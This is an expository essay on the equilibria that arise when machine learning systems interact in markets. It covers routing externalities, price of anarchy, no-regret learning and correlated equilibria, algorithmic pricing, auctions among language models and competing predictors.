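# Macroeconomic equilibria of machine learning systems: how interacting learners and markets shape aggregate outcomes

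## Learners, markets and equilibrium: the ideas needed

A machine learning system is a computer program that adjusts its predictions or actions in response to data or reward. Firms use such systems to set prices, trade securities and rank job applicants, and some people now use them to shop. How well each learner does depends on what the others do. Whether a price is high or low depends on what rivals charge, and similarly, a route is quick only while few drivers take it. Economists have long studied this kind of dependence among people and firms. Their tools can also be used to study what aggregate outcome a population of learners settles into, and how far that outcome is from what any of their owners wanted. "Macroeconomic" here refers to that aggregate outcome rather than to growth or employment.

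### A learning system as an economic agent

Economists model a decision-maker by specifying its objective, its possible actions, its information and, if it acts on behalf of another person or firm, who that principal is. A learner can be described in the same terms, with the objective of minimizing a loss (a measure of error) or maximizing a reward. For a petrol station's pricing program, the reward is profit, the actions are the prices it may post, the information is its own sales and the prices at the station across the road, and the principal is the station's owner. For a credit-scoring model, the principal is the bank, and the applicant appears only as data, despite having more at stake in the score.

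Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers build AI systems to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, which is also how economics describes a person. But they resist equating the two. A developer cannot write down a complete reward, just as two parties cannot write a contract for every contingency, so a system may be an optimiser while nobody is sure what it optimises. The evidence they review on large language models is mixed. Some experiments find choices consistent with maximising expected utility, while other work disputes that the models have stable preferences at all. Hadfield and Koh add that slight differences from human behaviour can grow once many agents respond to one another. If so, good results from testing one system at a time do not carry over to a market full of them.

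### Equilibrium and welfare

A participant's best response is the strategy that serves them best, given what everyone else is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Such an outcome is stable but not necessarily good.

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) describes a maze whose left branch holds twice as much food as its right. A lone mouse does best by always going left, yet real mice go left only about two times in three. This behavior makes sense when many mice share the food. Suppose 300 mice face 200 morsels on the left and 100 on the right. If they all go left, each eats two thirds of a morsel, and a single mouse that turned right would have 100 to itself. If they split two to one, each eats one morsel and none gains by switching, so the split is an equilibrium,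 and in this case a good one.

Another kind of equilibrium is the market-clearing (or competitive) equilibrium, in which prices make the amount of each good people want to buy equal the amount on offer, and every buyer and seller treats those prices as given. Treating prices as given is a reasonable assumption for a shopper who is one among millions, but not for a program that sets the price for one of two petrol stations in a town. Nash equilibrium is the better tool for that case.

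Judging an equilibrium requires a measure of social welfare, the total benefit to all affected parties. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, write it as an average over the population of w(x) · u(x, y; π), where u is the benefit to a person with features x and outcome y under a policy π, and w is the weight a planner chooses to give that person, even if everyone is weighted equally. Accuracy differs from welfare even with a single model and no competition. In their example, a school trains a model to predict which students extra tuition would help through an exam. The most accurate such model still does not account for how much a pass is worth to each student, and some of the students it selects may not turn up.

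Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard that requires no weights. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could benefit one person without harming another. The usual obstacle to efficiency is an externality, which is an effect on others that the decision-maker neither pays for nor is paid for.

### The first welfare theorem

The best-known argument for leaving self-interested agents to the market is the first welfare theorem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) gives a version in which every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if two conditions hold. Markets must be complete, meaning there is a market for everything people care about, and agents must be locally nonsatiated, meaning that whatever bundle of goods they have, they would prefer some slightly different one.

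The proof is short for an economy that only exchanges existing goods. Suppose another division of the same goods left one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the person who gains could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their full budget, because otherwise the money left over would have let them buy a bundle better than the one they chose. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than all budgets combined, and so more than the economy's goods are worth. This is a contradiction, because the new bundles contain the same goods.

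Those lines rely on the assumptions that each person chooses for herself, chooses what is good for her and takes prices as given, and that her welfare depends only on her own bundle. Learners call all of these into question, most clearly the assumption that each person chooses for herself. *Post-AGI Economies* describes the classical setting as one in which only humans, not their tools, make choices, and argues that delegation to AI separates the chooser from the person whose welfare counts.

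Hadfield and Koh examine what happens when an AI shopper imperfectly reflects the preferences of the person it shops for. At given prices, that person ends up with a worse basket, as if she had made a mistake herself. Market prices also come to reflect the shoppers' mistakes as well as people's wants, which makes them less useful as signals. This second harm does not arise if markets are large and the mistakes average zero and are independent of one another. A bias towards one marketplace, shared by every copy of a popular shopping agent, would violate this condition.

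The distortion need not hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh also report a model by Dai and Koh in which systematic errors in AI purchases change the shape of demand and push prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off. The outcome is far worse in a model by Ely and Szentes, where machines can produce either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly tell well-functioning machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. Neither result is a forecast, but they show that once the assumptions fail, theory alone is not enough to determine even whether consumers gain or lose.

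Even where the theorem applies, the efficient outcome can be unfair, with one person holding nearly everything. The theorem also does not show that a market ever reaches equilibrium.

### Two roads

The standard example of a bad equilibrium goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), he was probably the first to notice that self-interested routing is inefficient. In the example, two roads join the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it takes no time when empty and an hour when everyone uses it.

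Now give every driver a navigation app that finds the quickest route for that driver. The short road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster so long as anybody is on the wide one. Every app therefore picks the short road, x equals 1, and every trip takes an hour. The alternative is a short calculation, which Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, works through. With a share x on the short road and the rest on the wide one, the average time is

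x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers then take thirty minutes, and the other half still take an hour. Some drivers are better off and none are worse off, so the equilibrium is not even Pareto efficient.

Every app worked correctly, in that it accurately forecast an hour's travel and served only its own user. But the apps left out the delay that each driver imposes on others. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives the general rule that an extra driver on a road with travel time c(x) adds c(x) + x · c′(x) to the total, of which the driver bears only the first term. On the short road, where c(x) = x, the sum is 2x, and the best split is where 2x equals the wide road's 1, with half the drivers on each road. Each app bases its choice on x alone. One well-meaning developer could not fix this, because at the even split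 any app with a user on the wide road could save that user half an hour by switching roads, and an app that didn't would soon lose the user to one that did.

Better learning does not fix this either. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall against the best single fixed route in hindsight goes to zero. Sakos notes that in routing games of this kind, such learners on average reach this same equilibrium.

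The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total attainable, here 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden proves that 4/3 is also the highest possible ratio for any network in which each road's travel time has the form ax + b and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If instead a few large players each control a sizeable share of the traffic, the ratio can reach 5/2. If congestion sets in suddenly, so that travel time on the short road is x to the power p, the ratio grows without limit as p rises, and is about 3.5 at p = 10.

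The loss also depends on how much traffic there is. Let total traffic on Pigou's two roads be M, with x now the amount on the short road. If M is below one half, everybody takes the short road at equilibrium, which is also the best plan, so nothing is lost. If M is 10, total travel time is 10 at equilibrium against a best possible 9.75, a loss of under 3 per cent. The loss is largest between these extremes. *When is selfish routing bad?* shows that, for a broad class of networks, the ratio of equilibrium travel time to the best possible approaches 1 in both light and heavy traffic. It also constructs a three-road network where the inefficiency persists in both cases.

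Giving drivers more options can make every trip longer, as Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In his network, traffic divides evenly between two routes and each trip takes 3/2 units of time. If a link that takes no time to cross is added between the midpoints of the two routes, every driver's best response is to use it, and each trip then takes 2 units. More information can have the same effect. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, cite earlier work on an "informational" version of the paradox, in which telling drivers about more of the available routes raises total travel time.

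### Four ways the aggregate departs from individual aims

Pigou's drivers suffer from an externality because each driver's choice of road delays others. Learners can also fail to meet their owners' aims, or the public's, when they compete less intensely, make correlated errors or affect the data they learn from.

When sellers' programs stop undercutting one another, competition weakens, and the sellers earn well while buyers pay higher prices. Hadfield and Koh point to experiments in which independent pricing algorithms arrive at supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those of the one-shot Nash equilibrium. One explanation they discuss is that the algorithms explore too little to discover that a price cut would be profitable. Because sellers gain here, whereas everyone loses on the roads, whether the outcome counts as a failure depends on whose welfare is included in the total.

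Correlated error matters because large systems rely on mistakes cancelling out. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge the value of a product by about £10, in random directions. Their average error is about ten pence. If all 10,000 run the same model and make the same mistake, the average error is £10, and the price shifts accordingly. Reliance on the same or very similar models is called algorithmic monoculture, and it can do harm even when the shared model is more accurate than each of the models it replaced.

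Feedback arises when a learner's output changes the data later used to train or judge it. Prediction that alters its own test data is usually called performative prediction. For example, a navigation app that reports a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. Feedback can also limit what a learner observes, since a lender that rejects a group of applicants never finds out which of them would have repaid. Jordan describes a platform that serves users, learns from their data and sells the data to third parties. Users who object to the sale may leave, which changes what the platform can learn, so the data is a product of the system rather than a fixed input.

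Real cases mix these mechanisms. In a single rush hour, a navigation app used by most of a city's drivers causes congestion, repeats one error across thousands of cars and changes the traffic data it records.

### Where the programme comes from

Most of these ideas predate the current interest in AI agents, and Jordan credits algorithmic game theory and research on multi-agent learning, among other fields. His contribution is to argue that they belong at the centre of AI. He objects to the goal of building a single machine that thinks like a person because he thinks it makes the social consequences an afterthought, and he wants designers to treat social welfare as "a first-class citizen". In practice, this means studying equilibria where an engineer would study optima. It also means supplementing game theory, which predicts the outcome of given rules, with mechanism design, which looks for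 rules that produce a desired outcome.

Hadfield and Koh write for economists and mostly list open questions, such as whether agents that can read each other's source code will require new equilibrium concepts, and who is legally responsible for a contract that an agent has signed. Jordan is more hopeful about markets, though he has a stake in one of his examples, a music marketplace whose board he sits on. Both texts are agendas, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

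### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, and changing one assumption can reveal a new harm. Earlier routing models let any amount of traffic enter a road. Toso and colleagues gave their two roads limited capacity and proved that traffic converges to a single stable equilibrium. They found that heavy use of apps by drivers who follow their directions can lengthen trips and also keep some traffic from ever entering, leaving it queued at the entrance even though the two roads together have room for it.

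Simulations give more detailed but less general results. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS records, street maps and actual recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100 per cent. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence and by 4 to 7 per cent in Milan. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as adoption rose. In Rome, they then rose with some services to as much as 9 per cent above the level without any app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. A service that optimised each route for fuel followed a similar pattern to the others.

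Such a study can isolate one cause, which is impossible in a real city, but its result depends on the simulator's inputs. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the simulated apps could not steer drivers away from jams the apps had caused. This may overstate the crowding. They cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut average travel time by 6.5 per cent. The two findings are compatible if adoption or traffic differed enough, but neither simulation can show which is closer to an ordinary weekday.

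A laboratory experiment places real learners in an artificial market. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents make convenient subjects because trials are cheap, can run at scale, and can have the same stakes as a real deployment. They cite work in which language models cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but failed in Battle of the Sexes, a game where both players want to meet but prefer different places. Such experiments show what particular models do under particular instructions. Applying the results to a real market requires assuming that the models behave the same way outside a test and that firms would give them similar instructions.

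Only field studies use data from the market itself. German petrol stations took up algorithmic pricing from 2017, for example, and their prices show what happened with real customers. But it is hard to establish whether the algorithms caused a change in prices. Stations choose whether and when to adopt, perhaps because their local market is already changing, and researchers usually see the prices but not the program that set them.

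## What theorems say about where learning agents settle

Some theorems apply even to learners whose code is private. They assume only that, over many rounds, a learner does about as well as some simple alternative would have done. This assumption limits the possible joint behaviour of a whole market.

### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose several players meet in the same game for T rounds. Write s(t) for everyone's actions in round t, s₋ᵢ(t) for the actions of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Player i's regret is

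Rᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t)) − Σₜ uᵢ(s(t)).

The first sum is what the player would have earned by always choosing a fixed action a while the others played as they did, and the second is what the player actually earned. For a no-regret learner, Rᵢ(T)/T goes to zero whatever the others do. Such learners are easy to build. One standard method is multiplicative weights, which keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round, and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. Its regret grows only as the square root of T, so its average regret goes to zero.

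Suppose we write each round's joint actions on a card and draw one of the T cards at random. If everyone plays what the card shows, player i's expected payoff is the second sum divided by T. If player i instead commits to action a before the draw while the others follow the card, player i's expected payoff is the first sum, evaluated at a, divided by T. The most player i can gain by committing is therefore Rᵢ(T)/T. If everyone's average regret is at most ε, nobody can gain more than ε this way, and when ε is zero, this is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. As T grows, average play approaches the set of such equilibria, but not necessarily any single member of the set.

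Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this leaves open. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose instead that after each round the loser switches to the action that would have beaten the winner's, and the winner repeats their action. If Ann starts with rock and Bob with paper, Ann moves to scissors, then Bob to rock, Ann to paper, Bob to scissors, Ann to rock and Bob back to paper. Over these six rounds each player wins three times, for a total score of zero, and uses each action twice. Any fixed action would also have scored zero, so neither player has regret, and how often they use each action matches the Nash equilibrium. Yet they keep cycling through the same six rounds and never tie, whereas at the equilibrium they would tie a third of the time.

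Ann and Bob's rule is not no-regret, since an opponent who knew it could beat it every time. But no-regret learners can cycle too. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews results in which time averages converge while the play itself is periodic, diverges or is formally chaotic. A market's monthly average prices could therefore look like an equilibrium even if its daily prices never do.

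Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares the player's earnings with what they would have been under the best rule π that replaces each action with another throughout:

maxπ Σₜ uᵢ(π(sᵢ(t)), s₋ᵢ(t)) − Σₜ uᵢ(s(t)).

In the six-round cycle, Ann plays rock twice, losing once to paper and beating scissors once. Playing scissors in those two rounds would have given her a win and a tie, one point more. Replacing paper with rock would also gain her a point, as would replacing scissors with paper, so her swap regret is three points in six rounds even though her ordinary regret is zero.

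The card argument works again, except that each player now sees their own action on the card before deciding whether to follow it. If nobody gains by replacing any action they might see, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is the usual example, because a driver who sees green does best to go when the other road has a red light. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that learners who respond optimally to well-calibrated forecasts of one another reach the set of correlated equilibria. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell later found a simpler rule with the same result, in which a player switches from the current action to another with a probability proportional to the regret for not having made that swap in the past.

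As *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) restates, every pure Nash equilibrium is also a mixed Nash equilibrium, every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A bound on the harm in the worst coarse correlated equilibrium therefore applies to all four types.

### Bounding the cost of play that never settles

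The price of anarchy for Pigou's two roads compared a Nash equilibrium with the best plan. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points out that such a comparison is meaningful only if the players reach a Nash equilibrium. His remedy is a condition on the game called smoothness. Let Cᵢ be player i's cost and C the sum of everyone's costs. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ below 1, if for any two outcomes s and s*

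Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The left side of the formula adds up the cost each player would bear after switching alone from their part in s to their part in the better plan, s*. The condition limits how much the other players' behaviour can raise those costs.

Let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the cheapest outcome. No player gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side, and hence at most λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s). Moving the last term across gives

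C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that each player does no worse than with the fixed action s*ᵢ. A no-regret learner meets that requirement on average. With regret now measured in cost, adding up over rounds gives

Σₜ C(s(t)) ≤ λ · T · C(s*) + μ · Σₜ C(s(t)) + Σᵢ Rᵢ(T).

Dividing by T and rearranging gives the same ratio, plus a term that goes to zero as average regret does. This holds even if the learners don't know the best plan and never stop cycling.

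Congestion games show where the numbers come from. Let each road's travel time be ax + b when x drivers use it, and suppose x drivers use a road in outcome s and y in outcome s*. A driver who switches to this road finds at most x + 1 drivers on it, herself included, so the y switchers together pay at most y(a(x + 1) + b). For whole numbers,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²,

with equality when y is 1 and x is 1 or 2. Multiply this by a, handle the b terms in the same way and add up over all roads, and the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The bound is 5/3 divided by 2/3, or 5/2, the figure given earlier for traffic with a few large players. If every driver is negligible, the extra 1 disappears. The inequality yx ≤ y² + x²/4 then gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the bound is Pigou's 4/3.

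*On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* reports that, for congestion games in general, the worst pure Nash equilibrium attains the smoothness bound. The worst-case inefficiency is therefore no greater for learners that never settle than for those that do. The guarantee also holds for a larger set of distributions than the coarse correlated equilibria, and Nadav and Roughgarden characterise that set exactly in *The Limits of Smoothness*.

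The method has limits. According to *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019), it does not apply if the social cost exceeds the sum of the players' own costs in even one outcome. That excludes any measure that counts harm to bystanders, such as the harm traffic exhaust does to people living beside a road. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends the bounds to players whose private preferences are independent of one another, but notes that no general extension exists for correlated preferences.

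### Why learners need not reach a Nash equilibrium

Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium as a prediction by arguing that players will eventually reach it. This assumption is unnecessary for bounding costs when a game is smooth, but it still matters for predicting what learners will do, and several theorems give reason to doubt it.

In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, players may adjust to their own payoffs and to what the others do, but not to the others' payoffs. Many firms are in this position because they can see a rival's prices but not its costs.

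Learning can lead players to equilibrium in typical games even if it does not in every game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games with many players and comparatively few actions each. In all but an exponentially small fraction of those that have a pure Nash equilibrium, players reach one by following a simple rule in which they move to a best response but sometimes stay where they are. A real market is not a random draw from all possible games, so the result does not show that learners in any particular market would reach equilibrium.

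Computational difficulty also limits how quickly learners can reach equilibrium. As Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recount in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, no efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every game, even with only two players, unless the problem classes P and PPAD are equal. P contains the problems that computers can solve efficiently, and PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Most computer scientists doubt that the two classes are equal. If simple learners reached equilibrium quickly in every game, running them would be an efficient algorithm. So unless the classes are equal, simple learners cannot converge quickly in every game, but this argument does not rule out slow convergence.

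Milionis and colleagues go further, in a theorem whose final version appeared in 2023. They consider any continuous rule that determines players' next mixed strategies from their current ones alone, without randomness. Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop in the space of strategies. The loop surrounds a hole, but the whole space has none, so a continuous flow cannot bring the whole space onto the loop without tearing it. Under any such rule, some starting points lead to cycles or to states that are not equilibria, or play moves away from an equilibrium it had reached. They also find a family of nearby games, too large to be isolated exceptions, in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria. Their method covers approximations of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

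Biggar and colleagues, two of whom worked on that theorem, explain that its exact version is narrow. The game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and the theorem uses a strong definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, a convergent rule always exists, because the rule can pick one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. But that requires finding the equilibrium first, which is the hard computational problem. They conjecture that any rule that is easy to compute at each step and converges in every game would imply P = PPAD. They prove such results for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open. However, Milionis and colleagues note that some random dynamics do reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

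Neural networks learn by following gradients, which can fail to reach an equilibrium even in very simple games. *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) describes two firms with profits w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁² and w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₂², where ε is small and each firm chooses its own w. If the other's choice were fixed, each firm would easily find its single best choice. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose zero. But if both start at 1 and follow their own gradients, each firm's increase makes a further increase more profitable for the other, and both choices grow without bound. In a second example, cutting one player's learning rate to an eighth made a stable pair unstable. Both results support Hadfield and Koh's concern about testing systems one at a time.

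Balduzzi and colleagues prove that gradient learners can produce any continuous pattern of motion in some game, so no general prediction is possible. They do get convergence when firms interact only in pairs, one firm's gain from each interaction is exactly the other's loss, and each firm's profit is strictly concave in its own choice. Gradient learning in continuous time then reaches a Nash equilibrium at any combination of learning rates. Requiring gains and losses to cancel excludes unpriced harms like the delays on Pigou's short road. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) finds that a family of no-regret learners also approaches Nash equilibrium when a smoothness argument proves that equilibria are fully efficient.

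### What a no-regret learner can still lose

A no-regret guarantee does not protect a buyer from a seller who knows how the buyer's program learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to an automated bidder. In its example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. A seller who posts the best fixed price earns an average of 1/4 per round. The buyer's program learns separately for each value of the item and is "mean-based", meaning it almost always picks the action with the best average result so far. Multiplicative weights and several other common methods are mean-based.

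The seller allows only two bids, 0, which never wins, and 1, which always does. The winner pays nothing for the first T/2 rounds and 1 per round after that. The program soon learns to bid 1. When the item is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, so its running total stays positive until the end and the program keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 1/4, the running total stays positive only until round 2T/3. The seller collects T/6 between rounds T/2 and 2T/3, when the program always buys, and another T/6 afterwards, when it buys half the time. The seller earns T/3 in total, compared with T/4 from the best fixed price.

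The program has no regret throughout. When its value is 1/2, it ends with zero gain, the same as if it had never bid. By adding more bid levels, the seller can collect almost all of the T/2 that the items are worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based bidders. Refusing to bid above the item's value protects the buyer only partly, since the seller can still collect 7T/24 in the same example.

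The overpaying looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, the program cannot tell whether the high prices are a passing anomaly or the new norm. They also construct a no-regret learner that resists the scheme. When the item is worth 1/2, this learner also compares its results with what it would have gained by acting as it does when the item is worth 1/4, and so it learns to stop overpaying sooner. Against this learner, the seller can do no better than charge the ordinary monopoly price. Principals whose shopping agents have the same no-regret guarantee can therefore end up paying very different amounts.

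### High prices without threats

Among sellers, the same weakness can hurt customers. Economists usually use "collusion" to mean high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them, as Q-learning programs have learned to do in simulations. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that near-monopoly prices don't require such punishment. In the paper's basic model, two sellers with no production costs choose prices on a grid of k steps up to 1, the most the buyer will pay, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. If the game is played only once, no price in a Nash equilibrium exceeds 2/k, which is close to zero on a fine grid.

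The first seller deploys a no-regret learner. The second ignores its rival and draws its price from the same distribution every round, so it cannot threaten anyone. Suppose it draws uniformly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the monopoly price. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability about 1 − p and earns about p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore settles near half the monopoly price, and the second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price. Both earn far more than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

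The second seller can do better by drawing its price from a different distribution, in which the price exceeds p with probability v/p for every p from v up to 1. Any price in that range then earns the learner about v, and a small adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The second seller now earns v · ln(1/v), which is largest when v = 1/e. At that value, each seller makes about 0.37 per round, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices. The bound they prove is lower but very general. Prices stay above a small fixed fraction of the monopoly price for any no-regret learner and any response that earns at least as much as uniformly random pricing.

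If the learner also has no swap regret, the two programs can form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither owner could gain more than a vanishing amount by deploying any other program. Yet the second seller has very high regret, because the learner charges almost 1, and against those prices the second seller could have sold in every round by charging slightly less. Regret is calculated with the other players' actions held fixed, but the learner would have responded to the lower price by cutting its own.

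If every seller has no swap regret, however, prices become competitive, because average play approaches a correlated equilibrium and the correlated equilibria of this pricing game are competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two earlier papers that prove the same for a more general model. Ordinary no regret on both sides does not guarantee competitive prices, because the game also has coarse correlated equilibria with high prices. But prices do become competitive in the basic model when both sellers use mean-based no-regret learners, the same type of program that a clever seller can exploit when the program is a buyer. Because prices depend on the combination of programs, a regulator who audits regret would have to examine every seller in the market.

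### Auctions among language models

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to markets where AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so agents bid below their value. If the best agent bids too far below its value, a worse one gets the prompt. The paper defines welfare as the winning agent's value and reports equilibrium welfare as a share of the best attainable.

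This share is known to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, by a smoothness argument. Suppose a bidder with value v faces a highest rival bid of B. She could draw her bid b at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). Her profit when she wins is v − b, which cancels the density, so her expected profit is at least (1 − 1/e)v − B. In equilibrium, the bidder with the highest value earns at least this much on average, the other bidders do not lose money, and the platform collects at least B. Adding these together cancels B, so the bidders and the platform receive at least 1 − 1/e of the highest value in total. The bound holds even when values are correlated, because the alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value. It also holds for bidders who have no regret at each value they may have.

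When values are independent, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent, and Trivedi and colleagues show that it degrades gradually as values become slightly dependent. Their main result concerns close competition. If the second-best agent's value is always at least a fraction α of the expected top value, the winning bid cannot fall below that floor. Equilibrium also secures 1 − 1/e of whatever lies above the floor, so the total guarantee is

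α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e.

With α at one half, this is about 82 per cent. A floor that agents sometimes miss helps less, unless many agents reach it. If two models reach 90 per cent of the expected top value at least nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at 63 per cent. With four such models it rises to 74 per cent, and with sixteen to 84 per cent.

To compare these guarantees with how an auction among real models performs, Trivedi and colleagues used scored answers from 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from similar prompts, subtracted a cost based on the model's size, and computed approximate equilibrium bids. The auction reached 99.2 per cent of the best attainable welfare, and 98.8 per cent when they chose equilibrium strategies to minimise welfare. Their theorem guarantees at least 79.9 per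 cent for this market. Sending every prompt to the single best model reached 78.1 per cent, and choosing the best model for each of twenty types of prompt reached 89.4 per cent.

The welfare loss was larger when fewer strong models competed. In a market with one strong general model and three weak ones, the low-welfare equilibrium lost 5.1 per cent, while a comparable market with two strong models and two weak ones lost only 0.8 per cent. The experiment used real data on answers, but an algorithm searched for the equilibrium bids. No language model chose its own bid, so the experiment does not show whether deployed agents would bid this way. The welfare total also counts only the agents and the platform, because in the economic model, users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them.

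## Models of firms that compete with predictors

In the auction among language models, each model's answers were fixed and only the bids could change. A firm that trains its own model also decides which users the model will serve well. If users can choose another firm's model, the model that attracts the most users may not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

### Market share instead of accuracy

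Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz introduced competition between predictors in *Best Response Regression* (2017), where each of two firms earns the share of cases it predicts more accurately than the other. *Regression Equilibrium* (2019), also by them, extends the model to any number of firms. Suppose several websites estimate what flats will sell for. Each user has a flat with known features, a sale price that emerges later, and a tolerance for error. A site satisfies the user if its estimate is within that tolerance of the sale price. The user picks at random among the sites that satisfy them, and each site tries to maximise the share of users it wins. In one illustration, the line with the smallest squared error satisfies 20 per cent of users, while a line that ignores the upward trend in prices satisfies 60 per cent.

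These firms do reach a Nash equilibrium, although the previous section gave several reasons why learners may never reach one. For a user whom n firms satisfy, define a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A firm that begins to satisfy a user whom n others already satisfy wins that user with probability 1/(n + 1), and the user's score rises by the same amount. So whenever a firm changes its predictor, the average score changes by as much as that firm's market share. If firms switch only to gain share, the average score rises with every switch. In a finite sample of users the score has finitely many possible values, so the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. With ten firms the average score cannot exceed 2.929, so if every switch gains at least one percentage point of the market, the firms make at most 292 switches.

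The proof assumes that users accept any estimate that is good enough. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that an equilibrium may not exist if each user rewards only the most accurate firm.

### When better data serves users worse

In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) study how users fare at equilibrium when every firm's data improves. Firms in their model classify users instead of estimating a number. All firms see the same description of each user, as they might if they all built on the same pretrained model. Each user chooses at random among the firms that classify them correctly, or among all firms if none does.

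In one example, three firms compete for users who look identical in the data. A share α of the users need answer B and the rest need answer A. If all three firms offer A, each has a third of the market, because in this model even the users who need B must choose a firm. A firm that switches to B wins those users and loses everyone else, so its share becomes α. When α is 0.3, switching would lower the firm's share, so every firm offers A and 30 per cent of users get the wrong answer.

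When α is 0.4, one firm switches and takes 40 per cent of the market, which leaves its rivals with 30 per cent each. A second firm that switched would get only half of that 40 per cent, or 20 per cent, so neither rival does. Every user now finds a correct firm, so the loss to users under competition falls from 0.3 to 0, even though the best single predictor would now be wrong for 40 per cent of users instead of 30.

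The same thing can happen with an unchanged population. In an example from Jagadeesan and colleagues, 60 per cent of users need one answer and 40 per cent need the other, and at first the firms cannot tell them apart. Three firms split as above, so every user can get the right answer from at least one firm. The firms then gain a feature that divides users into two equal groups. The less common answer in each group is right for 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so the best single predictor's error falls from 40 to 30 per cent. The firms still split over the first group, but they all give the second group its more common answer. The fifth of that group who need the other answer, or 10 per cent of all users, can no longer get it from any firm.

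For the general result, let α(x) be the share of users with description x who need the less common of two answers. With m equally well-known firms that can use any rule based on x, the equilibrium loss is

E[α(x) · 1{α(x) < 1/m}],

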